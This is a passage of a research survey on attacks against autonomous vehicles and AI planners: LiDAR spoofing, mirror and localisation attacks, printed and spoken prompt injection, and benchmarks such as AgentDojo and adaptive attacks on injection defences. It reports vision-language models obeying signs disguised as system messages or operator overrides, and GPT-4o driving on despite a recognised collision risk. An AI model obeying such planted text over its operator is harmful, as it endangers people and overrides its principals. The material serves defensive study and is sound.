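Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, list eight earlier physical studies of LiDAR spoofing, none of which had a range over 15 metres or a target moving faster than 5 km/h. For their own tests, they built a roadside device that detects a LiDAR's infrared light and automatically tracks and aims at the sensor. It could target a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

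An attack that removes objects from the scan succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its reported braking distance. At 60 km/h, a car covers the 90 metres before that point in 5.4 seconds, or about 54 scans at a typical ten scans per second. The attack assumes a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

Results also depend on the sensor's generation. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern, so an attacker who knows it can place false points at chosen positions. Sato and colleagues injected at least 1,000 points this way at 60 km/h. Many newer sensors randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes it almost impossible to arrange false points in a chosen shape. Some also use pulse fingerprinting to check that a return comes from their own laser, apparently by the interval between two pulses.

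Removing objects is easier than creating fake ones, because the attacker only has to overwhelm the real returns. Random timing does little to prevent this. Fingerprinting helps more, but an attacker's rapid pulses can match the expected interval by chance. An improved attack from Sato and colleagues removed over 96% of the points within an area of 20 by 16 degrees on three commercial sensors, despite fingerprinting. Against the fast-moving car, it worked until the car was 40 metres away. A more complex fingerprint would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distance.

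The high-speed runs were component tests. Sato and colleagues also ran a system test, in which a vehicle controlled by the open-source software Autoware failed to detect a car-sized obstacle and hit a mock car. According to their project page, the removal test was run at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The team therefore showed accurate aiming at high speed, but a crash only at low speed.

### False objects made with mirrors

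The mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues needs no timing or aiming at a moving sensor. A LiDAR pulse bounces off the mirror onto another surface and returns the same way. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it calculates the distance as

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

Here $d_{LM}$ is the distance from the sensor to the mirror, and $d_{MS}$ is the distance from the mirror to the other surface. If the mirror is 5 metres away and reflects a wall 4 metres from it, a false wall appears 9 metres away, behind the mirror. The sensor receives its own pulses, so random timing and fingerprinting should give no protection.

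In a system test, a car running Autoware drove itself around a closed car park at 8 km/h. Six mirror tiles created a false object that the software labelled as a car with 74% confidence, and the test car stopped for it. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the object appeared only a few metres away and the test car braked abruptly. At 60 degrees, it stopped well before the turn. With two tiles, the software labelled the false object only as "unknown".

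Yahia and colleagues also made a 50 cm traffic cone disappear from the scan, and Autoware marked its position as free space. This is weaker evidence of danger because they tested driving decisions only with the false object. A camera might well have seen the mirror, which stood between the sensor and the cone. Rear-end collisions happened only in a driving simulator.

### Attacks on a vehicle's position

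A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is. The software compares each scan with a map or earlier scans and looks for the movement that makes them line up. If an attacker adds or removes walls, the wrong movement may fit best.

Nagata and colleagues tested SLAMSpoof, whose preparation the section on labour and equipment described, in a component test on a ground robot outdoors. The device was up to 50 metres away. These are the resulting errors in the estimated position:

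| Localisation algorithm | Removing points | Injecting points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres can make a vehicle touch the lane line. But the algorithms used LiDAR alone to estimate position, and the researchers limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which excluded more distant landmarks. The errors are also in the software's estimate of the robot's position, not in its actual path.

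In simulation, injection did more damage than removal, the opposite of the result in physical tests. The simulated attacker could add a complete wall, but the real laser could fill only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers.

SLAMSpoof works best in open places with few landmarks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to places with many landmarks, such as city streets and interiors. The new attack shapes the false wall to pull the position estimate in one direction. It also moves the wall between scans, but not so far that the software rejects it. In simulations on recorded routes, the share of attacks that caused an error of at least 3 metres rose from 22.8% with a fixed wall to 87.2%.

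An indoor component test gave a success rate of nearly 100% on three algorithms, two of which also use motion sensors. However, this figure comes from running the software 100 times on each recording with different random settings, not from 100 separate laser attacks. The sensor was a VLP-16, an older model that Cao and colleagues also used in 2019. Nagata and colleagues say the attack may have limited effect on newer LiDARs with random timing or fingerprinting. They also propose a defence that compares the LiDAR estimate with motion sensor data. In simulation, it detected 97% of the errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

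### Other sensors and combined attacks

Researchers have attacked the other sensors on vehicles too. Zhang and colleagues describe what false signals can do to each and what limits them.

| Sensor | Effect of a false signal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Adds, hides or moves objects | The signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object takes a strong one |
| Camera | Light distorts the picture or changes how software reads a traffic light; sound can blur the image by disturbing the stabiliser | Aim, lighting and nearby objects, which fill many pixels and are hard to disguise |
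| Satellite navigation | Shifts the estimated position | Precision of only metres, and other sensors that give a different position |
| Motion sensor | Sound or electromagnetic interference creates false movement | Short range, precise alignment and shielding |

A vehicle that combines sensors can use a camera to reject a false LiDAR object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested false objects that appear in both camera and LiDAR data. They inserted matching images and LiDAR points of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded street scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The perception model detected 85.5% of the false objects.

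This simulation assumes the hardest part of the attack has already succeeded. A real attacker would have to project the image and inject the points at the same place, within about a tenth of a second of each other, while the vehicle was moving. Khan and Hasan also copied the false objects from real ones in other scenes, so the 85.5% may mainly measure how often the model recognises genuine cars and pedestrians. It is unclear how much the false image contributed, because their detector, PointPillars, is one of the three that Sun and colleagues fooled about 80% of the time with LiDAR points alone.

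The table shows which results belong to which grade of evidence.

| Work | Simulation | Component test | System test | Product test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | – | False walls indoors | – | – |
| RP2, SIB and FTE, 2018–2022 | – | Hidden signs | – | One unnamed car (FTE) |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | – | – | – | Altered speed-limit signs |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | – | Four cars at 5 mph |
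| Cao and colleagues | Braking and blocked traffic | Blind replay and laser measurements | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues | False cars in recorded scenes | Up to 200 false points | – | – |
| Sato and colleagues | – | 60 km/h, from 110 m | Collision with a mock car | – |
| Yahia and colleagues | Rear-end collisions | Hidden cone | Stop for a false car at 8 km/h | – |
| Nagata and colleagues, 2025 | Choice of attack location | Robot outdoors | – | – |
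| Nagata and colleagues, 2026 | Recorded city routes | Sensor indoors | – | – |
| Khan and Hasan | 400 recorded scenes | – | – | – |

None of these LiDAR attacks has reached a product test on a vehicle that customers use.

### How an error travels through a vehicle

Zhang and colleagues organise sensor attacks with a System Error Propagation Graph, which traces how sensor errors lead to physical consequences. Some nodes represent physical attacks, such as a laser aimed at a LiDAR. Others represent errors inside the vehicle, such as a false detection, or physical consequences, such as a collision or sudden braking. Arrows show which event can cause which, and under what condition. An arrow can start from several nodes, for example when the software merges camera and LiDAR errors.

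Each node has attributes that help determine whether the error can continue. Precision is how well the attacker controls the error. Continuity is how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame, and an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity. Intensity is how far the error exceeds ordinary faults. The graph also records how close the error is to the vehicle, whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

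Suppose a laser makes the delivery vehicle's LiDAR report a car that isn't there. On the shortest path through the graph, the detector reports a car just ahead, the software accepts it and the vehicle brakes hard. The false car must be close to the vehicle, but a nearby car should return many points, and creating a false one within 5 metres is difficult on a modern sensor.

Zhang and colleagues describe a longer path that avoids this problem:

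1. The laser creates a moving false car at medium distance, in most frames but not all.
2. The tracker fills the gaps and treats the detections as one vehicle, which raises continuity from medium to high.
3. The prediction module extends the car's movement and forecasts that it will soon be in the way, which changes the distance from medium to close.
4. The planner brakes because of the forecast.

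On both paths, the LiDAR data has to outweigh the camera data when the software combines them. Zhang and colleagues consider the longer path achievable with existing techniques, but they did not test it on a vehicle. Some of their other findings suggest it would be difficult. An earlier study found it much harder to sustain a prediction error for six frames than to cause one in a single frame. Apollo also smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction if the object is too slow. The neural predictor that researchers have attacked runs only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

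Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. In a small study, 15 researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each measure, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The graphs help identify the conditions an attack must meet, but they don't give the probability that it will meet them.

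An attack can fool one component without affecting how the vehicle drives. A camera may still see an object that a laser has removed from the LiDAR scan, but researchers tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against combined sensors. Weather, poor aim and limited knowledge of the target make the errors an attack causes less precise. A tracker can keep following an object through a few missed detections, so an attacker has to keep hiding it. A missed stop sign causes a collision only if someone else is crossing, and a vehicle whose map includes the sign may stop anyway.

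Later stages can also make small errors worse. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in three simulations with recorded driving data. When they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the software stopped predicting its movement. A one-second delay in the LiDAR data hid a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made the software wrongly predict that another car would accelerate towards it. Zhang and colleagues inserted all three faults directly into the data, so whether an attacker could cause them on a real road remains untested.

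## Written and spoken commands in the physical world

A printed pattern or a false LiDAR echo makes the perception software describe the scene incorrectly. A sign with a written command can work even when a vision-language model reads every word correctly. The words reach the language model alongside the operator's instructions, and the model has to infer which are orders and which are just part of the scene. The sign works only if the model reads the words and then treats them as an order.

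### Reading a note and obeying it

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the two steps separately. They took overhead photographs of a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note just below the baskets. Three models received the photographs and an order, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and wrote out what a robot arm should do. The tests used 20 attack notes, one harmless note, three layouts and three versions of the order.

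| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when mentioned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The last column is the product of the other two, because the models mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. These mentions don't show how the models decided, because each model had to name a basket before explaining its choice. The explanation may be a later justification, and a model that didn't mention the note may still have read it.

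The note's success depended heavily on its wording. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes disguised as a system message, a safety rule or an operator's override succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's order. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed unless the operator's order spelled out a rule to rewrite. When it did, they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini.

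The study has 5,670 trials but only 567 combinations of picture, order and model, because the researchers repeated each one ten times with the models' randomness set to zero. The arm never moved, and the note was always in the same place.

### Printed signs and digital ones

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, designed an attack that doesn't require querying the target. A language model wrote many candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the one that a separate open model read most reliably in simulated scenes. The attacker does need to know the system's name. In a small test, four models assigned the name Nova ignored a sign addressed to Bob and obeyed one addressed to Nova.

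The researchers then drove a small ground vehicle with a camera past printed signs, and the attack succeeded about as often as in simulation. However, their test of success was loose, because the model's reply only had to contain the attacker's target word. A reply that quoted the sign but refused to obey it would count as a successful attack.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, placed whiteboards, notes and billboards in a virtual office, home and suburb. The attack succeeded if the model misdescribed the scene, for instance by calling an office a library. When GPT-5 planned the attack, a single suggested position succeeded about 30% of the time, while a planner that compared candidates and learned from earlier ones reached about 60%. In real rooms and streets, people wrote the text and placed the objects by hand. The 216 real-world pictures include digitally altered copies, and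 only 36 were originals if every photograph had all five alterations.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, studied signs in view of smart glasses, whose wearer might ask where the exit is or whether there are stairs ahead. They tested 12 models on 600 digital pictures and more than 200 photographs taken with the glasses. They report maximum attack success rates of 96% for digital pictures and 60% for photographs, but their results for bright photographs taken within 2 metres include five rates of 100%, three of them for Qwen3-VL-235B. Each of these five rates seems to be based on only about 26 photographs.

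*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) covers drones and driving. The researchers had a language model propose short phrases, tried them on the target model, then searched across many pictures for the most effective combination of phrase and colours. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen the safe roof landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs once the dangerous roof carried a sign. For a physical test, they put printed signs on or near an obstacle in front of a small robot car and gave the car's photographs to the model, which had to choose whether to stop.

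| Study | Digital or simulated | Printed sign, real camera | Same outcome with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, navigation, six models | 71–98% | 80–98% | – |
| Li and Chen, two models | 63–67% | 52–56% | – |
| Li and colleagues, stated maximum | 96% | 60% | – |
| Burbano and colleagues, driving, GPT-4o | 82% | 88–93% | 2–4% |
| Burbano and colleagues, driving, InternVL | 51% | 42–54% | 17–33% |
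| Samarakoon and colleagues, three models | – | 5–29% | 0% |

Apart from the two maximums, the digital and physical rates are fairly close, which is encouraging for an attacker. But the physical scenes weren't copies of the digital ones, so a difference of ten points either way means little. The last column also matters because InternVL chose the attacker's action a third of the time in the digital driving test with no sign in view.

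### Legible signs against computed patterns

Words plausibly still work after being captured by a camera more often than computed patterns do. A word only has to remain recognisable, whereas a pattern often depends on the camera preserving fine details that suit one model's weights. Vision-language models have also learned from huge numbers of photographs that contain text in many fonts and lighting conditions. If this is right, the success rate should fall more slowly for a legible sign than for a pattern as the light fades or the distance grows.

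| Change | Ling and colleagues, six models | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B | Li and colleagues, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright to dark | 61–100% to 55–97% | 55% to 48% | 18% to 13% |
| Front to side | 67–99% to 3–31% (at 60°) | 61% to 52% (at 45°) | 15% to 11% (at 45°) |
| Near to far | 81–99% to 5–36% (1 to 5 m) | 67% to 29% (1 to 2.5 m) | 26% to 0% (1 to 2.5 m) |

Poor light reduced the attack's success only a little, as expected, but distance reduced it a lot within a few metres. The attack is highly robust to viewing angle, as Ling and colleagues claim, but only up to about 45 degrees. Viewing angle also limits computed patches, and *AngleRoCL* (2025) proposes a way to make generated patches work from more angles.

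Resolution probably limits the distance at which a written command works. In an image from a camera with 30 pixels per degree, a letter 10 cm high is about 17 pixels tall from 10 metres away but only 3 from 50 metres. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested written jailbreaks in digital images on four models and found that they almost never worked in a 6-pixel font. An attacker can use bigger letters or wait for the vehicle to come closer, and one clear reading may be enough for the attack to work.

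How easily people can read a written command doesn't reliably predict whether the attack will work. When Ling and colleagues rotated the text by 45 degrees in simulation, ten volunteers still gave it the highest legibility rating, but the attack's success rate fell to between 34% and 65%.

Burbano and colleagues made the most direct comparison between written signs and a computed pattern, in the drone-landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time on LLaVA v1.6, even though the researchers had full access to the model's weights. A patch covering 64% of the picture succeeded 40% of the time. Their written signs succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4o and 66% on InternVL. But the signs and patches were tested on different models, the pictures were digital, and the researchers had more reason to perfect their signs than their patch. The comparison suggests that words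 are an easier way to redirect this kind of planner, but it doesn't show that they work better at a distance, because the researchers didn't vary the distance.

An attack can also be both legible and computed. In the same landing task on GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases succeeded 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% of the time in optimised colours. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time. A person could read all of these signs, but much of their effect came from colours found by search, and a camera or the light at sunset might alter those colours.

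So the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis for light but does not settle it for distance. For a fair test, researchers would print a sign and a pattern at the same size, photograph both from the same positions and show the photographs to the same model.

Evidence from written labels, which mislead a model without giving it a command, suggests that text works almost as well on physical objects as in digital images. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which handwritten labels reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 percentage points and digital imitations had much the same effect. In the paper's own simulation, stickers naming an object misled a household robot in 68% of 59 usable episodes. The wrong label stayed in the robot's map after the sticker left its view, and the robot sometimes delivered the wrong object. However,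 Iranmanesh and Liu had to add the image model CLIP to the robot's perception software, because the original software didn't respond to written words.

### Whether stronger models resist better

In the smart-glasses study, larger models were generally easier to mislead, and Li and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model. This may be partly because larger models are better at reading text in images. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted their signs because it was worse at this, a protection that disappears as models improve.

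Model size alone doesn't explain how well a model resists these attacks. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant model in the robot-arm study, while the larger Qwen3-VL-235B was the most vulnerable on smart glasses. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested three kinds of injected text on five language models controlling a simulated robot. A model with 70 billion parameters and one with about 4 billion followed the injected text every time. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted a plain override but always followed the other two kinds.

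Reasoning about danger didn't reliably help either. In the robot-car test, GPT-4o identified that driving forward could cause a collision but still proceeded because the sign suggested that it was safe. An explicit rule to ignore instructions in the scene did help. When Samarakoon and colleagues added it, the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini and from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. They point out that even without the rule, Gemini had explicitly rejected notes more often than GPT-4o, so the rule reinforced existing behavior.

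None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's results with injected text suggest that newer models would obey fewer signs, but those tests didn't use a camera.

### Spoken commands

Voice assistants obeyed attackers' commands long before they contained large language models. In the DolphinAttack experiments of 2017, researchers played commands at pitches too high for people to hear, and assistants such as Siri and Alexa carried them out. In 2019 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that microphones also respond to a laser whose brightness varies like a sound wave, and they used one to send commands to a smart speaker from as far as 110 metres. The assistants had a limited set of functions, though some could open a door or make a purchase.

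A robot controlled by a language model can act on a much wider range of remarks. Dorzhiev turned injected commands into computer-generated speech, transcribed it with the speech recogniser Whisper and passed the text to a simulated robot's language model. The commands kept their meaning despite transcription errors. But Whisper transcribed each recording only once, and the audio came straight from a file, so the test included no echo, distance or background noise.

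*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examined false safety alerts that an attacker could play through a hidden loudspeaker to make a robot stop. Steinberg and Gal gave four vision-language models a picture of a room, a household task and a transcript with the alert inserted. Averaged over models and defences, a blunt order to stop succeeded 34% of the time. A warning that the motor was overheating, which can't be checked by camera, succeeded 11% of the time, and warnings of a spill or a nearby child about 2%. Two different alerts worked better than the same one twice, apparently because the models treated the second as confirmation. In longer conversations, the success rate reached 98%.

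Both robot studies convert speech to text before the model receives it. A model that receives sound directly could use the voice or its direction to tell an operator from a loudspeaker, but it would also be vulnerable to computed changes in the sound that a transcript leaves out. In 2023 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used such changes to hide instructions in sound files, and a model that accepted audio followed them, though the researchers didn't play the files through the air.

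### Signs that a vehicle has to obey

The simplest defence is to cover all text before the model sees the picture. In the robot-arm study, this stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. But the arm was sorting plastic fruit, which requires no reading, while a delivery vehicle has to obey a diversion sign or a worker holding a board that says "slow". Burbano and colleagues point to videos of autonomous vehicles already struggling with such workers. They also argue that checking the identity of whoever gives an instruction works in a household, where the trusted people are known in advance, but not on a public street.

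Other defences leave at least some text in place.

| Defence | Study and model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene | Li and Chen, two models | 63–65% | 43–49% |
| Have the model check its plan against the original order | Samarakoon and colleagues, GPT-4o | 27.0% | 4.1% |
| Blur only text that a language model finds suspicious | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B, three tasks | 100% | 12–15% |
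| Look for objects placed in an implausible way | Li and Chen, two models | 63–65% | 39–42% |
| Compare views as the camera moves | Li and Chen, two models | 63–65% | 50–51% |

Some of these reductions are large, but the tests mostly leave out the hard case of telling a false diversion sign from a real one. A plan that follows a real diversion also departs from the original order, so the second check could reject it. A false sign can have the same wording as a real one, so no filter that judges only the wording can tell them apart. Placement checks catch a sign that seems to float, but not one that an attacker has hung properly.

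Dorzhiev's filter did well in a test, letting through 10% of disguised attacks and blocking none of 20 harmless commands. But it is unsuitable for the road because it blocks any text that names two destinations, and genuine corrections or diversions often name two.

Another option is to obey signs that ask for caution and verify all others. This would stop a placard from sending the vehicle through a crossing full of people, but it would make the vehicle easy to immobilise. Steinberg and Gal tested seven sets of defensive instructions, and those that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards. Some models stopped less often but got stuck acknowledging the alert or calling for help, which still kept the robot from its task.

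Burbano and colleagues propose judging whether an instruction suits the vehicle's situation and mission, without relying on who wrote it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, recommends that a language model should not control the motors directly. Together, these ideas suggest that a sign should only influence which action the vehicle chooses from those a separate system has already found safe. A false diversion sign could then delay the delivery vehicle or lead it to a place where someone can rob it, but it shouldn't make the vehicle hit anyone. Neither work measures how well such a system handles a mixture of real and false signs.

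A separate channel for the operator's orders may also help. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, false alerts succeeded 2% to 4% of the time when the operator's orders arrived as text and the transcript contained only other speech, compared with 5% to 14% when both came through audio. A separate channel makes it easier to tell the operator from a stranger, but the vehicle still has to decide which strangers are road workers.

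## What existing benchmarks measure and leave out

A benchmark is a shared test with fixed materials and rules that lets different teams compare results. Perturbations, jailbreaks and injected commands each have at least one widely used benchmark. These benchmarks differ in almost everything a tester must decide, including what the attacker knows and what counts as success.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist perturbations. The attacker knows the whole model. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the main track lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The limit is 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. A model's score is its robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still labels correctly under attack.

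Robust accuracy is too hard to compute exactly, so RobustBench estimates it with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth is a search that uses only the model's scores. Each attack runs only on the images the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. The true robust accuracy is either equal to the estimate or lower, because a better attack might succeed where all four fail.

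To keep the estimate reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation that runs for every picture, because these features often hide a weakness from standard attacks. A company whose defence has one of these features therefore cannot use the leaderboard to test it. The organisers argue on the RobustBench website that adaptive attacks, which target one defence, take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. They still accept results from adaptive attacks and publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For the top model in 2021, an outside result lowered the figure only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

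The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 models. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the most robust model labelled 93.6% of pictures correctly when they were unaltered and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. They were 17.9 points below the best ordinary model, but that gap also reflects differences in size and design.

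*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks instead of models. The benchmark compares each attack's result with the best result that any of the attacks achieved within the same budget.

### Benchmarks for jailbreaks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply harmful requests and a judge, and leave the choice of attack to whoever runs the test. JailbreakBench also includes 100 harmless requests to check whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. According to Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, HarmBench tests only single messages by design, so it misses attacks that build up to a request over a conversation.

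*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) also objects that HarmBench counts copyright violations along with other harms. Some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text. If such a model prints a song's lyrics, its score gets worse even though nobody has overcome a safeguard.

Version 0.5 of the AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, a draft from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system on plain harmful requests, then applies widely known jailbreaks and reports the drop as the "Resilience Gap". It covers text alone and text with images. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the systems, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between them. Maple and colleagues described version 1.0 in 2026.

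The gap between a model's rates of forbidden answers to plain requests and to jailbreaks can also be misleading. Suppose one model gives forbidden answers to 2% of plain requests and 12% of jailbreaks, while another gives them to 30% and 35%. The second model has the smaller gap, 5 points against 10, but is far less safe. Developers are also more likely to have blocked known jailbreaks than new ones.

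### AgentDojo and its successors

The standard benchmark for injected commands is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the benchmark's design. Each of the more than 900 tests pairs a user's task, such as summarising some emails, with an attacker's, such as sending private calendar entries to a stranger. The attacker's text goes into a marked place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. A program checks the result, so the test needs no judge.

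The built-in attack is a fixed, hand-written text, which Hofer and colleagues replaced with automated searches. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, a language model that rewrote the attack commands succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG. On GPT-5, they report about 5% success per attempt and 30% within four attempts. Four attempts at 5% could succeed on at most 20% of tasks, so the two figures probably count attempts differently. Commands they optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5.

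Where the text enters matters as much as the attack. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 8.8% of the commands in tool outputs and 74.6% of those in tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Across 13 models, moving the text reversed the relative ranking of 44.9% of all pairs of models. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half, so a model's rank for one entry point is a poor guide to its rank for the other. Still, for at least half of the models, the rate from the usual test was within 1.4 percentage points of the higher of the two rates.

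*AgentDyn* (2026) adds more open-ended tasks, mainly to measure how useful an agent remains with a defence in place. The paper acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest frontier models. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built on both benchmarks and replaced the fixed attack text with a language model that adapts its commands. For each target, the model writes and tries a new command six times, using the results of earlier attempts. Its only feedback is how often each command succeeded.

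### What the tests fix

The LiDAR spoofing studies described earlier each set their own conditions and measured different outcomes. Some used the same sensor model or driving software, which makes their results slightly easier to compare, but they did not run a common test.

| | RobustBench | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | AILuminate Jailbreak | AgentDojo | AutoDojo | LiDAR studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
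| Attacker's access | White-box | Depends on the attack | None needed to prepare the prompts | None needed to prepare the text | Number of successes | Varies |
| Limit on the input | A set amount of change to the picture | None | A set of known jailbreaks | Any text, in marked places | Any text, in marked places | Equipment and where it stands |
| Budget | Four standard attacks | Depends on the attack | Fixed prompts | One fixed text per pair of tasks | Six rounds | Varies |
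| Test of success | Wrong label | Judge | Judge | Program checks the agent's actions | Program checks the agent's actions | Missing points, false object, position error or braking |
| Transfer | Not scored | Only if the tester chooses such an attack | Same prompts for every model, no surrogate | Same text for every model, no surrogate | Not in the main score | Tested in a few studies |
| Physical delivery | No | No | No | No | No | In some tests |
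| Loss of usefulness | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Harmless requests, in JailbreakBench only | Not in the safety grade | Share of user tasks completed | Share of user tasks completed | Mainly in studies of defences |

The AgentDojo column describes the built-in attack. Researchers can plug in their own, as Hofer and colleagues did.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attacks that could change. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injected commands. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four filter the input or output, and two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

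For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search led by a language model, or human attackers. The automated methods all generate attacks, score them, keep the best and try again. The human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that add wording to the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attack to above 95% under the adaptive attacks. These rates vary with the model behind the defence, as the results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios show.

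| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed / adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed / adaptive attack | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% |
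| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score on that model. The 1% figure for Spotlighting has a similar explanation. It comes from Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was already trained to resist commands. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded on that model only 5% of the time.

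Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-wording defences add no robustness. That fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro well but fits those for GPT-5 Mini less well, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. The fall may be partly chance, because the researchers ran only one search per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs.

The contest's success rate depends on whether one counts challenges or submissions. Contestants beat every challenge, but on GPT-5 Mini no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded in any of the published results. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions worked with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, more likely because the two groups of submissions differed than because the defence helped the attackers. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting variants.

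Human contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The best individual contestant succeeded in 75%, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. OpenAI's GPT-Red later found more working attacks than human testers had, so people's advantage may have shrunk since then.

The study doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because attacks on those systems were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, which they tested on different benchmarks.

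### What a fixed test can show

A defence that fails a fixed test is weak, because anyone can copy the attack that beat it. Passing shows only that the defence stops the attacks in the test, and developers may have trained on those attacks or tuned a filter until it caught them all. A fixed test is therefore useful as a minimum standard and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

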